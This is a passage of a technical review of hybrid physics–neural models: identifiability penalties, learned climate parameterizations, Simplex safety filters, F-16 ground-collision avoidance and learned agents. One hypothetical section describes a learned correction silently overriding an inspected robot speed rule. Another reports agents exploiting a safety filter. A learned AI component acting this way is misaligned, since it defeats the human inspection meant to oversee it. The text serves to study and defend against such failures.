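For any w, the best g is half of what remains, (1 − w)/2. Substituting this gives ½(1 − w)² + 0.5w, which is smallest at w = 0.5. The network then supplies 0.25, and the remaining 0.25 is not fitted. So a third of the 0.75 that the model fits comes from the network, although the library could express all of it.

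The fully readable answer, w = 1 and g = 0, has a loss of 0.5, while the mixed answer has a loss of only 0.375. The sparsity penalty grows in proportion to the size of the readable part, but the size penalty grows with the square of the network's contribution, so it is almost zero when that contribution is small. Moving a little of the work to the network therefore always lowers the loss.

Worse, the network doesn't improve accuracy here. Without it, the same sparsity penalty gives w = 0.75, so the model still predicts 0.75 of each term. The network only takes over a third of the prediction, and with a sparsity penalty of 1 it would leave the readable part empty.

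Fitting the two parts in sequence doesn't solve the problem. The readable part learns only 0.75 of the two terms, and an unrestricted network then learns the remaining 0.25.

The counterexample depends on a sparsity penalty that shrinks coefficients, so it doesn't refute APHYNITY's own proof, which involves no sparsity penalty. Richter and Kilbertus acknowledge that some methods avoid the shrinkage by selecting the terms first and then refitting their coefficients without a penalty. They tried one such method without a network. It identified the pendulum's terms better than the shrinking version did, but its simulations diverged when the library lacked part of the dynamics.

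### Penalizing overlap instead of size

OrthoReg replaces the size penalty with one on overlap:

λ · Σ ⟨F_a, φ_j⟩², summed over all library terms φ_j

The angle brackets mean the product of the network's output and the library term, averaged over the recorded states. If this average is zero for every term, the network's output is *orthogonal* to the library, meaning it contains nothing the library could express on those data. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty.

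In the two-term example, an overlap penalty of strength 1 gives the same split as before, with readable coefficients of 0.5 and a network share of 0.25. At strength 100, the coefficients rise to 0.7475 and the network's share falls to 0.0025. A size penalty of 100 would do the same here, but it would also restrict the network to about 1 percent of any effect missing from the library, while the overlap penalty leaves those effects to the network. Neither penalty recovers the unexplained 0.25, because the sparsity penalty still shrinks the coefficients.

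Kon and colleagues introduced this kind of penalty into control in 2022, for formulas whose form is known. On their simulated machine it gave a stiffness of 0, a damping of 1.17 and a mass of 5.00, and the controller did well on both familiar and faster movements. The damping is still 17 percent too high, nearly the same as when the formula is fitted alone (1.18), because part of the low-speed friction resembles ordinary damping and the penalty assigns all of that part to the formula. The penalty can therefore give a unique coefficient that is wrong. A follow-up, *Unifying Model-Based and Neural Network Feedforward* (2022), extends the method to models that feed back their own past values, but for those models the argument for uniqueness is only heuristic.

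Richter and Kilbertus tested OrthoReg on four simulated systems. The clearest gains came on a pendulum with three extra forces that the library could not express. In the table, F1 measures how well the selected terms match the true ones, and 1 is a perfect match. The last two columns give the error in the predicted rates of change.

| Model | Terms selected | F1 | Error on familiar motion | Error with all constants raised by 20% |
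|---|---|---|---|---|
| Library alone | 11.4 | 0.43 | 0.0127 | 3,400 |
| Library and network, size penalty | 6.8 | 0.61 | 0.0141 | 790 |
| Library and network, overlap penalty | 3.6 | 0.93 | 0.0189 | 2 |

OrthoReg identified the equation far better, but when the models simulated whole trajectories of familiar motion, its error was about twelve times that of the size-penalty model. The last column is less impressive than it looks because Richter and Kilbertus divide each error by the squared size of the true signal, so a model that always predicted zero would score about 1. OrthoReg avoided an absurd forecast on the altered pendulum, but its forecast was still not good.

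Results on the other systems were weaker. For a Duffing oscillator that can settle on either of two sides, the models were trained on one side and tested on the other. OrthoReg's error was 4.93 and the size penalty's was 7.46, but the size penalty's error varied by about 6 between runs. On a predator–prey model, the methods hardly differed. On an epidemic model, OrthoReg selected about 7 terms where the size penalty selected 20, but OrthoReg's error on familiar data was nearly three times as high.

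The advantage disappeared once measurement noise reached a standard deviation of 0.1. All the methods then performed about equally, and F1 fell from around 0.9 to between 0.2 and 0.4. Some of this decline occurs because the training targets are rates of change estimated from the noisy measurements. Richter and Kilbertus limit their guarantee to additive models and to overlap on the recorded states. It does not cover a network that takes the readable part's output as its input. The method also helps less when the missing effect resembles something in the library.

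### Freezing the equation or bounding the network

Another option is to keep the readable part fixed during training. In *Model Augmentation for thermo-mechanical hysteretic dynamics*, Toolhally, Celik and colleagues (2026) model how a silicon wafer deforms as a chip-making machine heats it. Their physics baseline describes the heat exactly but ignores the wafer slipping on its supports. They freeze this baseline and start the learned correction at zero, so training begins from the baseline alone. In simulation, the combined model had a seventeenth of the baseline's error.

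Freezing the baseline's constants keeps them meaningful, and starting the learned terms at zero makes the network less likely to take over the baseline's role unnecessarily. A takeover is still possible because the learned terms are added to the baseline's output and could cancel it.

Straka, Duník and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Augmented Physics-Based Model for Estimation and Tracking*, limit the network's influence directly. Their radar tracker compares the combined prediction with the physics prediction at each step. If the two differ by more than a set limit, the program moves the network's parameters back toward values at which the network has no effect. An engineer can state the limit in physical units and apply it only to velocity, for example. The combined model fits less well when the physics is wrong by more than the limit. Because the limit applies to each step separately,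 small deviations can still accumulate over a long forecast.

### A better integrator that makes the model worse

A network can also adapt to flaws in the ordinary code around it. An equation of motion gives only a rate of change, so a program called a *numerical integrator* computes the sequence of states from it. Euler's method, the crudest, multiplies the current rate by the time step and adds the result to the current state. The Runge–Kutta method used for comparison here evaluates the rate four times per step and is much more accurate.

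Moradi and colleagues trained their port-Hamiltonian network, which has built-in energy accounting, on two simulated weights joined by springs and dampers. They trained one version with each integrator, using 0.1-second steps, and tested each version with both integrators. Errors are fractions of the output's standard deviation.

| Test step (s) | Trained with Euler, tested with Euler | Trained with Euler, tested with Runge–Kutta | Trained with Runge–Kutta, tested with Euler | Trained with Runge–Kutta, tested with Runge–Kutta |
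|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.029 | 0.093 | 1.026 | 0.019 |
| 0.05 | 0.053 | 0.094 | 0.059 | 0.019 |
| 0.02 | 0.077 | 0.094 | 0.030 | 0.019 |
| 0.01 | 0.085 | 0.094 | 0.024 | 0.020 |

Switching to a better integrator more than tripled the error of the model trained with Euler's method, from 0.029 to 0.093. Shorter steps also increased its error, even though they make Euler's method more accurate. Moradi and colleagues conclude that the network had learned to compensate for the integrator's errors and had not captured the real motion. When the model trained with Runge–Kutta was run with Euler's method, its error fell toward 0.019 as the steps became shorter, as it should for a correct equation.

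A simpler system, a frictionless weight on a spring that completes a cycle in about 6.3 seconds, shows how this can happen. With steps of 0.1 seconds, Euler's method adds 1 percent to the weight's energy at every step. A network trained through that integrator can match the recordings only by learning a friction that removes the extra energy. If the trained network is then used with an accurate integrator, which adds no extra energy, the learned friction wrongly slows the simulated weight. Energy accounting would not prevent this, since it allows any amount of friction.

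Yin and colleagues saw a milder form of the same effect. When they supplied the exact wave equation, adding the network still reduced the error, even though it should have had nothing left to learn. They attribute this to using different integrators to generate the data and to train the model.

These results suggest that replacing one part of a modular system is safe only if engineers retest the whole system, and probably retrain the learned part, afterward. This qualifies a common argument for modular designs, that engineers can improve one part at a time.

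### The same problem in an agent

When the network takes over the known part of a forecasting model, it makes the model's physical constants and extrapolations unreliable. In an agent, it can also mislead a safety inspector. Kon and colleagues' controller is already close to this case, because its formula and network both contribute to the force that the motor applies.

A warehouse robot's speed near people might be the sum of a written rule, "1 meter per second", and a learned correction. If training rewards fast deliveries, the correction may settle at 0.5, and the robot will pass people at 1.5 meters per second. An inspector who reads the rule will find it correct, and the program does execute it, but the learned correction determines the final speed. If the operator lowers the rule to 0.5 and retrains the robot, the correction can grow to 1.0 and keep the speed at 1.5.

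An inspector could detect this by logging the two contributions separately or by comparing the robot's speed with the rule. Good delivery times would not show the problem. The designer could prevent it by applying the limit after the correction, as a safety filter does, so that the correction cannot raise the speed above 1 meter per second. The limit would still depend on a learned detector of people, whose signals can contain more or less information than their labels suggest, as in some game-playing agents.

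## Climate models with learned components

Climate models with learned components combine physics equations with neural networks to simulate a planet's atmosphere. They divide the atmosphere into boxes, usually tens of kilometers wide or more, and track the temperature, humidity, pressure and wind in each. The *dynamical core* solves the equations of fluid motion to calculate how air, heat and moisture move between boxes. It cannot represent a thundercloud that fits inside a single box, so separate programs called *parameterizations* estimate the average effect of clouds, turbulence and other small processes on each box.

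The core is nearly a white box. Parameterizations are less transparent because they are simplified formulas with constants that experts adjust by hand. *A Framework for Hybrid Physics-AI Coupled Ocean Models* (Zanna, Gregory et al., 2025) points out that data constrain these formulas poorly, and that many assume a clear gap in size between the processes inside a grid box and those the grid can resolve.

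This makes parameterizations natural candidates for learning. A simulation with much smaller boxes can represent many of these processes directly. Running it for a century takes too much computing, but a few simulated days provide millions of examples. Researchers average its output over a large box, record how the clouds changed conditions in that box, and train a network to predict the effect from the average conditions. The learned part doesn't have to be opaque. For the ocean, Zanna and colleagues tried methods ranging from short equations with fitted coefficients to deep networks.

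### Good scores on stored data, crashes in the simulation

With a core C and a learned parameterization N, each step of the combined model is roughly

x(t+1) = C(x(t)) + N(x(t))

where x is the state of the atmosphere. In an *offline* test, N receives recorded states and its output goes nowhere except into a score. An *online* test is a full simulation, so N's own outputs help determine the states it receives next.

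A network can do well offline and still crash the simulation online because of a failure at the interface between the network and the core. Suppose it has learned from boxes that hold up to 20 grams of water vapor per kilogram of air, and a slight error leaves one box at 20.5, outside its training data. If the network then adds moisture instead of removing it as rain, the next step starts at 21 and the next estimate is probably worse. *climt-paraformer* (2026), which tests a learned convection scheme, describes the typical crash as small biases accumulating unnoticed until the system crosses a stability threshold.

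The largest public test of the problem began in 2024 as a contest on Kaggle, a machine-learning competition website, where about 700 teams competed for $50,000 in prizes. The contest used ClimSim, a dataset from a climate model that runs a small, detailed cloud simulation inside each column of a very coarse grid. Teams had to reproduce the output of those cloud simulations offline. Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Crowdsourcing the Frontier*, then tested five network designs from the winning teams online, along with an older design for comparison. They trained each design in five configurations from three random starting points, and coupled all 90 networks to the climate model for up to five simulated years.

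Most of the runs were stable, which Lin and colleagues consider a milestone, but offline scores predicted poorly which runs would be unstable. Networks that differed only in their random starting point had almost identical offline scores, yet in some cases one of the three crashed in the fourth or fifth year while the others continued. Giving the networks more input variables, such as recent changes in temperature and moisture, improved every design's offline scores. Online, it made one design that had drifted badly the most accurate for temperature, but it caused the first-place team's design, which had the best offline scores, to crash within ten simulated days.

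All of the designs also left too little moisture in the tropical air, and their offline errors had nearly the same pattern, so a more sophisticated network of the same kind would probably not fix this. Lin and colleagues suggest penalizing those errors directly during training. They tested a single climate on a grid with boxes over a thousand kilometers wide, and measured success against the detailed simulation, not real weather.

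### Ten stable years with a learned cloud scheme

Sarauer, Schwabe and colleagues (2026), in *From stable online coupling to decade-long climate simulations*, used a finer grid, with boxes 80 kilometers wide. In the climate model ICON, they used a neural network to replace all the formulas for how cloud droplets, ice, rain and snow form and disappear. They trained the network on just 12 days of a January simulation with 5-kilometer boxes.

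Two hand-written constraints kept the simulation stable. The first prevents the network from removing more water than a grid box contains. The simulation crashed within days without this constraint but ran for years with it. The second keeps each change within the range seen in training for similar conditions, and with both in place the model ran for the full ten years. Together they act as a small safety filter, typically intervening at fewer than 0.1 percent of grid points at a given time step.

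A third constraint was less successful. Sarauer and colleagues forced the network to conserve water exactly in every box. The simulation stayed stable, but clouds appeared in the wrong places. The constraint was easy to understand but wrong for this component, because rain falls from one box into the next, so the original formulas conserve water over a whole column of air rather than within each box.

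They also varied the amount of training data and the network's size. The offline score is R², the share of variation in the stored data that the network explains.

| Training samples | Network parameters | Offline R² | Stable for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 340,000 | 0.674 | 5 days |
| 20 million | 7,000 | 0.681 | 2 months |
| 1 million | 340,000 | 0.694 | 4 months |
| 20 million | 23,000 | 0.702 | 9 months |
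| 20 million | 88,000 | 0.713 | 2 years |
| 5 million | 340,000 | 0.722 | 1.3 years |
| 10 million | 340,000 | 0.733 | 6 years |
| 20 million | 340,000 | 0.742 | at least 10 years |

Sarauer and colleagues conclude that offline skill alone is not a good measure of online stability. That is a little strong for these figures, since the offline score ranks the networks almost perfectly. But the score does not indicate where stability begins. Of the two networks that scored 0.67 and 0.74, one lasts five days and the other ten years, a gap the scores alone would not suggest. The ClimSim crashes are better evidence for their conclusion.

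The learned scheme was stable, but it did not produce a better climate. Average temperatures were close to observations with either scheme, but the learned one produced 68.5 percent cloud cover, compared with 64.4 percent for the old formulas and 63.5 percent in observations. It also made the whole model three times slower, though nobody had optimized the code. After tuning, the two versions matched observations equally well in January, but the learned one did clearly worse in July. Sarauer and colleagues suspect this is because the training data came from January, and they plan to add other seasons.

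The researchers see an advantage in the network eliminating two adjustable constants, because modelers can use such constants to hide errors from elsewhere. But when they tuned the rest of the model, they changed other constants, such as the humidity at which clouds start to form, and they say these changes partly compensate for the excess cloud. The readable constants therefore hid some of the network's error, much as the heater's fitted resistance hid the missing heat leak.

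### Physics-based, hybrid and fully learned models

Two well-studied models allow a full-scale comparison. NeuralGCM, introduced in *Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate* (2023), keeps a dynamical core and uses a neural network for the small-scale processes. ACE2, from the Allen Institute for AI, has no dynamical core. Watt-Meyer, Henn and colleagues describe it in *ACE2* (2024) as a network with 450 million parameters that advances the whole atmosphere six hours at a time and simulates about 1,500 years per day. It is not a complete black box, because its designers made it conserve dry air and moisture exactly. Both models learned from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a forecasting model.

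In *Benchmarking Regional Thermodynamic Trends in an AI Emulator, ACE2*, Rucker, Baxter and colleagues (2025) gave both models the observed sea temperatures and sea ice and compared their regional trends from 1981 to 2014 with those in ERA5 and in conventional models. They count a type of model as capturing a trend if the ERA5 value falls within the middle 90 percent of its runs.

| Trend | Physics-based models | NeuralGCM | ACE2 |
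|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid Arctic warming | captured | captured | captured |
| Warming high above the tropics | too strong | captured | captured |
| Extreme heat, Western Europe | captured | captured | captured |
| Extreme heat, US Midwest | too strong | captured | missed |
| Extreme heat, US Southwest | captured | too weak | too weak |
| Drying, US Southwest | missed | missed | missed, but closest |
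| Drying, southern South America | missed | missed | captured |

According to the paper's key points, no model captured the heat trend in the Southwest, but according to its detailed results, the physics-based models did. ACE2 also most accurately reproduced how warming varies with height outside the tropics. Rucker and colleagues find this surprising, since one might expect a core to help there.

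On this record, keeping the core readable seems to reduce performance modestly. But the comparison isn't like for like, because ACE2 receives the carbon dioxide concentration as an input and NeuralGCM does not. Baxter, Rucker and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AIMIP models over the satellite era*, reran ACE2 with carbon dioxide held constant, and its warming over land disappeared. In physics-based models, a warmer ocean heats the land, which warms by 0.60 degrees over the 34 years when only the ocean changes and by 0.90 degrees with everything included. ACE2 had produced the right trend by using carbon dioxide as a shortcut, not by capturing the ocean's effect on land.

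A joint project allows a fairer comparison because every learned component trains on the same years of ERA5 and none receives carbon dioxide levels as input. Henn, Bretherton and colleagues (2026) explain in *AIMIP Phase 1* that carbon dioxide rises so steadily that a network can infer the date from it and memorize when particular events happened. Under these rules, Baxter and colleagues found that NeuralGCM followed the observed land warming closely, while a version of ACE2 barely warmed. Several other fully learned models came close to the observed trend, so a model can do this without a physics-based core. However, trends varied far more among the learned models, from −0.28 to 1.18 degrees, than among the physics-based ones, from 0.63 to 1.06.

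NeuralGCM's close match to the observations is also somewhat suspect. If the ocean alone accounts for about two-thirds of the land warming, as the physics-based models indicate, a model without carbon dioxide should show less land warming than was observed. NeuralGCM doesn't, so its learned response to the ocean probably includes some of the warming that greenhouse gases caused directly.

The core doesn't ensure that a model reproduces slow processes either. *Benchmarking Atmospheric Circulation Variability in an AI Emulator, ACE2* (Baxter, Pahlavan and colleagues, 2025) found that both models reproduce tropical waves and the interaction of storms with the jet streams, which take days to weeks. Neither reproduces the winds high above the equator that reverse about every 28 months. Some physics-based models get the timing of this cycle right but make it too weak. The learned models probably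 fail partly because training scores them over hours or days, during which an error in a 28-month cycle adds almost nothing to the score.

### A warmer ocean

As in the small benchmarks, the main reason to keep a physics-based core is extrapolation, since the equations of motion still hold in a warmer climate. Researchers test extrapolation by raising the sea temperature everywhere by the same amount. No observations exist for such a world, so they compare the results with those of physics-based models.

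In *Hierarchical Testing of a Hybrid Machine Learning-Physics Global Atmosphere Model*, Chen, Leung and colleagues (2026) ran NeuralGCM with the ocean up to four degrees warmer. The table shows how much the air near the surface warmed for each degree of ocean warming.

| Ocean warming | NeuralGCM, one-year runs | NeuralGCM, 36-year runs | Physics-based models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 degree | 1.01 | – | – |
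| 2 degrees | 0.94 | 0.97 | – |
| 4 degrees | 0.89 | 0.75 | 1.05 |

In the long runs, two degrees of ocean warming heated the air by about 1.9 degrees, but four degrees heated it by only 3.0, compared with 4.2 in the physics-based models. The second two degrees had little more than half the effect of the first two. Chen and colleagues expect NeuralGCM to warm too little because it lacks feedbacks from the land, but that alone doesn't obviously explain why the effect shrinks.

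In NeuralGCM, global rainfall rose by about 4.1 percent per degree of warming, close to the 3.4 percent in physics-based models. Its changes in circulation were less convincing. As the ocean warmed, it moved the southern jet stream toward the equator, whereas physics-based models move it toward the pole. It also failed to weaken the tropical circulation, probably because the learned treatment of convection doesn't carry over to a warmer world. And it cooled the air high above the tropics too much. In the historical record, that air cooled mainly because of carbon dioxide and ozone loss, but the oceans warmed over the same period, and the network seems to have learned to link the cooling to ocean warming.

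Designers can reduce this kind of failure by choosing which variables pass between the physical model and the learned component. *Improvement of a neural network convection scheme by including triggering* (2025) reports that a learned scheme did better in a warmer climate when it received relative humidity instead of the total amount of water. Warm air can hold much more water than cold air, so the total soon exceeds the range seen in training, but relative humidity stays between zero and roughly 100 percent in any climate. Training the scheme on a climate four degrees warmer also helped, and that version still worked in the present climate.

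### Training through the core

The more fundamental remedy for online failure is to train the network while it is running inside the model. Offline training minimizes

Σ ‖N(x(t)) − r(t)‖²

where r(t) is the recorded effect of the small-scale processes. Online training starts the whole model from a recorded state, lets it run for K steps, and minimizes

Σ ‖x̂(k) − x(k)‖², summed over k = 1, …, K

where x̂(k) is the simulated state and x(k) the recorded one. The network now encounters the states that its own errors produce, and training penalizes it for where they lead.

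*Batched NN 4D-Var* (2026), which develops a hybrid version of a weather forecasting system, gives a second reason to train this way. The paper's offline method measures the error that builds up over a window of several hours and divides it evenly among the time steps. Errors don't grow evenly, so the correction for a single step can be quite wrong.

Online training has to calculate how a small change in the network's first output affects the error K steps later, so the error signal must pass back through the core. *NORi* (2025), a paper on a learned scheme for mixing in the upper ocean, notes that existing climate models don't allow this, and that online training needs a lot of memory and computing power. NeuralGCM's developers wrote a new core that lets the error signal pass back. They gradually lengthened the training runs for a later version from six hours to five days, according to *Neural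 general circulation models optimized to predict satellite-based precipitation observations* (2024).

Five days is still very short for a climate model. NeuralGCM stays stable for decades, but researchers in these studies fixed the global average surface pressure because the core otherwise drifts. ACE2, trained on six-hour steps, also runs for decades, and the ICON scheme ran for ten years with offline training, constraints and repeated coupled tests. Online training is therefore one of several ways to make a model stable.

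After online training, engineers can no longer validate the parts separately. A network trained offline to output "warming by clouds" estimates that quantity, so anyone can compare its output with a detailed simulation. Online training adjusts the same output so that the core and the network together match the weather, and the output may then no longer estimate warming by clouds alone. Rucker and colleagues suggest that NeuralGCM's network may have to compensate for biases in its core, which could cause errors elsewhere and might explain some of ACE2's advantage. The network that learned to correct Euler's method had the same problem, and jointly trained driving systems can have it too.

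It also makes errors harder to trace. By the third day, NeuralGCM's Pacific storms are 50 to 63 percent too strong and too large. Chen and colleagues can't say how much of the error comes from the core and how much from the network, and they propose experiments with the network switched off to find out.

The loss is smaller than it sounds for stability, because the ClimSim runs show that a separate test can guarantee little. One successful coupled test doesn't guarantee lasting stability either. The convection scheme that used relative humidity ran stably for five years in its host model, but its developers warn that it might not if learned components replaced other parts of that model.

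## Aircraft with a simple safety controller around a complex one

Tests can't guarantee that a learned controller will fly an aircraft safely, just as they can't guarantee that a learned climate component will stay stable. Aerospace engineers manage without that guarantee by letting a complex controller fly the aircraft and adding a simple one that takes over before the complex one can cause a crash.

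The computer scientist Lui Sha described the best-known version, the *Simplex architecture*, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). The broader term for such designs is *run-time assurance*, because they rely on checks during operation rather than on verifying the complex controller beforehand. The component that performs these checks is called a safety filter.

Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with two programs for sorting lists, a slow one that engineers have verified and a fast one that they haven't. The fast program can rearrange the items but can't change, add or delete any, and a checker goes through its output once to confirm the order. If the order is wrong or the program misses its deadline, the slow program sorts the list instead. The output is correct whatever the fast program does, for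 example, if it were quicksort and someone gave it one of the rare lists that make it very slow.

An action is harder to check than a list. A single rudder command often can't be judged right or wrong, so Simplex checks where the command would take the aircraft.

### How the switch works

A Simplex system has a high-performance controller, a simple controller and a switch. The high-performance controller can be a neural network, an untested program or a person. The simple controller usually does the job less well, but engineers have verified that it keeps the system safe from a known set of starting states, the *recoverable states*:

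R = { s : starting from s, the simple controller never leaves S }

Here S is the set of safe states. An aircraft diving steeply ten meters above the ground is still in S, because it hasn't hit anything, but it is not in R.

At each step, sensors measure the current state and each controller computes a command. The switch predicts the state that the high-performance controller's command would produce. If that state is in R, the system executes the command. Otherwise it executes the simple controller's command. Sha's rule is to reject any command that might lead to instability and accept all others.

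The proof of safety assumes that the system starts in R. If the switch accepts a command, it has checked that the next state is in R. If the switch rejects the command, the simple controller acts from a state in R and keeps the system in R. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so the system never leaves R.

The proof does not depend on any facts about the high-performance controller. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) reports that a system with this design stayed safe even when an adversary attacked its neural controller. Engineers can also replace the high-performance controller without redoing the proof. The physics models did not allow such a replacement because their networks had adapted to a particular integrator. *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis* (Crenshaw, 2008) describes an early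 prototype in which developers uploaded untested programs to a machine while it was balancing a rod on a moving cart.

The Boeing 777 uses a similar arrangement. According to Sha, its sophisticated control program has a backup based on the control laws of the older 747, which had been in use for over 25 years. The newer program is supposed to keep the airliner within the conditions the backup can handle.

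The proof depends on three assumptions that Sha lists: faults in the complex part can't corrupt the switch or the simple controller, the simple controller runs on time, and it works despite every fault the designers assumed could occur. The proof also assumes that the system starts in a recoverable state, the switch predicts the next state accurately, and the sensors report the true state.

The last assumption is often the weakest. Crenshaw says that the rod-balancing prototype could not have prevented a fall caused by a faulty sensor, and that any such system withstands only the faults its developers anticipated. The small cars in her laboratory sometimes collided, partly because the vision system misjudged where they were. Her redesign located them correctly at least 99 percent of the time and gave each position a confidence level, so that a car could stop when its position was uncertain.

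### A braking example

Suppose a vehicle approaches an obstacle at 20 meters per second. The simple controller can only brake, at 5 meters per second squared, and braking starts half a second after the switch acts. The distance needed to stop is

d = v·t + v²/(2a) = 20 × 0.5 + 20²/(2 × 5) = 10 + 40 = 50 meters

The switch must therefore act 50 meters from the obstacle. Until then, the complex controller can do whatever it likes within that speed.

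Now suppose the measured range can be wrong by 8 meters. A reading of 58 might mean a true distance of 50, so the switch must act at 58. If the reading was accurate, the vehicle stops 8 meters earlier than necessary. This margin reduces performance, and it can also limit speed. A vehicle whose sensor reaches only 50 meters must be able to stop within 42, which limits it to about 18.1 meters per second.

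An error in the measured speed is more dangerous. If the sensor reports 16 meters per second, the switch calculates a stopping distance of 8 + 25.6 = 33.6 meters and waits until then. But the vehicle is really moving at 20, so it covers 10 meters before the brakes engage and has 23.6 left. Its speed at the obstacle is

√(20² − 2 × 5 × 23.6) = √164 ≈ 12.8 meters per second

That is about 46 kilometers per hour, although the switch followed its logic exactly. The interface failed because the switch treated the signal as the true speed. To guard against readings that are 4 meters per second too low, the switch would have to treat a reading of 20 as 24 and act at 69.6 meters. An inaccurate brake model can also lead to a collision. If a wet road reduces braking to 4 meters per second squared, a vehicle that starts the procedure at 50 meters hits the obstacle at about 8.9 meters per second.

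Engineers can lose less performance by calculating the recoverable states more precisely. *Provable correct and adaptive simplex architecture* notes that verification methods often leave out recoverable states, which causes unnecessary switches. Its design avoids some of these switches by making further checks during operation. Engineers can also improve the simple controller. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) designs backup controllers to make the recoverable region as large as possible and to bring the system back by a deadline. In the braking example, brakes that decelerate at 8 meters per second squared could delay the switch until 35 meters.

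The tutorial *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) contrasts Simplex, which hands over control completely, with filters that change the proposed command only as much as the constraint requires. Such a filter would start to limit the vehicle's speed before full braking became necessary.

### Automatic recovery on the F-16

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) protects F-16 fighters in much the same way, with a human pilot as the complex controller. According to Shapiro's *Point of Recovery*, the system predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent and the pilot doesn't respond, the system rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up at 5 g (five times the normal force of gravity) and returns control to the pilot.

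The height needed for this depends strongly on how steep the dive is. An aircraft at 200 meters per second that pulls up at 5 g loses roughly 140 meters of height from a 30-degree dive and 500 from a 60-degree one, even if it is already upright. A fixed minimum altitude would therefore be either too low for steep dives or so high that it constantly interfered with ordinary low flying.

Shapiro lists three design rules, in order of priority:

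1. Do no harm. The system must not make the aircraft lose controlled flight or exceed the limits of the aircraft or pilot.
2. Do not interfere. Pilots must still be able to fly low, attack ground targets and fly in close formation.
3. Prevent collisions.

Preventing collisions comes last because pilots can override the system, and it can't protect them if they switch it off. According to Fighter Sweep, a military aviation site, the older F-16 system only gave warnings, which often came late or were false. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* ranks avoiding nuisance warnings above recovering the aircraft, and argues that a well-designed automatic system can almost eliminate them. If a more cautious version could prevent 98 percent of crashes when switched on, but half the pilots turned it off, it would prevent only 49 percent.

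Engineers tested the system on 103 flights, with 1,670 automatic recoveries and no failures, before the Air Force began installing it in 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* lists 12 aircraft and 13 pilots, and the total is probably higher by now. In one case, a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn of more than 8 g and fell from an altitude of over three miles to below 4,400 feet before the system pulled the jet out of its dive. Shapiro reports that the student had less than four seconds left.

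According to Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe*, engineers have adjusted the path predictions, recovery maneuvers and altitude buffers since 2010 to widen protection and reduce nuisance activations. Aviation Week reports that the US Navy will install the system on two types of its jets.

This record is strong evidence that a small set of readable rules can safely overrule a skilled pilot. But the task suits such rules unusually well, because the ground doesn't move, the map is stored in advance, and one maneuver works in nearly every emergency. Avoiding other aircraft is harder because the system needs their current positions. AFRL described a combined air-and-ground system as ready for use except that it lacked a suitable data link between aircraft.

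### Learned agents in the X-62A

The X-62A is a modified F-16 that the US Air Force uses to test new control software. In December 2022, learned agents flew it for the first time, in a program run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. DARPA (2023) says the agents faced simulated opponents with simulated weapons, and a safety pilot was on board to take over if necessary. No major problems occurred, but the aircraft behaved somewhat differently than it had in simulations. In September 2023, an agent flew a dogfight against a human pilot in another aircraft.

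Public accounts describe several levels of protection. The agents first trained in simulation. *Autonomy for the World*, by Shield AI, a company that develops such agents, describes millions of simulated dogfights per day and a three-phase testing process before live flight. Breaking Defense reports that the team encoded safety algorithms for the AI pilot and sometimes revised the flight control software within a day.

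An older layer of automatic "safety trips" surrounded the agent. Bill Gray, one of the safety pilots, told The Air Current that the team left these unchanged because they protected the aircraft very well. He said that every test counted as low risk, meaning no riskier than normal F-16 flying, even though the agents were "completely unproven". The main attraction of Simplex is that engineers can change the untrusted part quickly while the part that protects the aircraft stays the same.

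Safety pilots were the last layer of protection. Edwards Air Force Base says they could disengage the AI independently and never had to during the dogfights. That is encouraging, particularly since an official quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine cited dozens of midair collisions between human-flown fighters over the last few decades. But it doesn't show how often the automatic trips intervened, or whether the agents would have been safe without them.

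Tests have since moved to other F-16s. In these flights, a person supervises the AI and can intervene (D'Urso, 2026, *DARPA and USAF Fly F-16 with VENOM Autonomy Modification*). The flights began only recently (Stassis, 2026, *Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s*).

### Whether agents come to depend on the filter

The Simplex proof holds whatever the complex controller does, but the filter can affect what a learned controller learns. Suppose an agent learns to drive the braking vehicle by trial and error, with the filter always on. If it accelerates toward every obstacle, the filter prevents a crash by braking at 50 meters, and the agent scores well for arriving quickly. The agent has no reason to learn to brake, so it will crash without the filter.

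Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, tested whether agents become dependent on their safety filters. They studied 880 agents that balanced a pendulum or docked a spacecraft in simulation, using several kinds of filter and ten random starting points for each setup. They tested each agent with and without its filter. Agents sometimes became dependent, and this varied with the random starting point. Dependence was less likely if training penalized the agents whenever the filter intervened.

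Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, found a clearer effect in a simulated robot that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or walls. Their filter limits how fast the robot may approach an obstacle:

approach speed ≤ α × distance

If α is 1 per second, the robot may approach at up to 2 meters per second from 2 meters away, but only 0.5 meters per second from 0.5 meters away. The filter removes only the excess speed. In some versions, training also penalizes the robot for proposing actions that the filter has to correct.

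| Task | Training | Success with filter | Success without filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Docking in two dimensions (Hamilton and colleagues) | filter | 92% | 34% |
| | filter and penalty | 73% | 46% |
| Docking in three dimensions (Hamilton and colleagues) | filter | 50% | 44% |
| | filter and penalty | 89% | 92% |
| Navigation (Yang and colleagues) | filter | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| | filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
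| | penalty only | – | 91.9% |
| | neither | – | 51.4% |

The docking figures are for one training algorithm and one type of filter. In the navigation task, a robot trained with the filter did worse without it than a robot that had never had one. The penalty removed most of this dependence. Yang and colleagues propose removing the filter after training, partly because noisy sensors and limited computing power make it hard to run on a walking robot. A humanoid robot trained this way avoided obstacles and climbed stairs without the filter. But in the simulated task, removing it raised the failure rate from 1 percent to 7.3 percent, so keeping it seems wise where practical.

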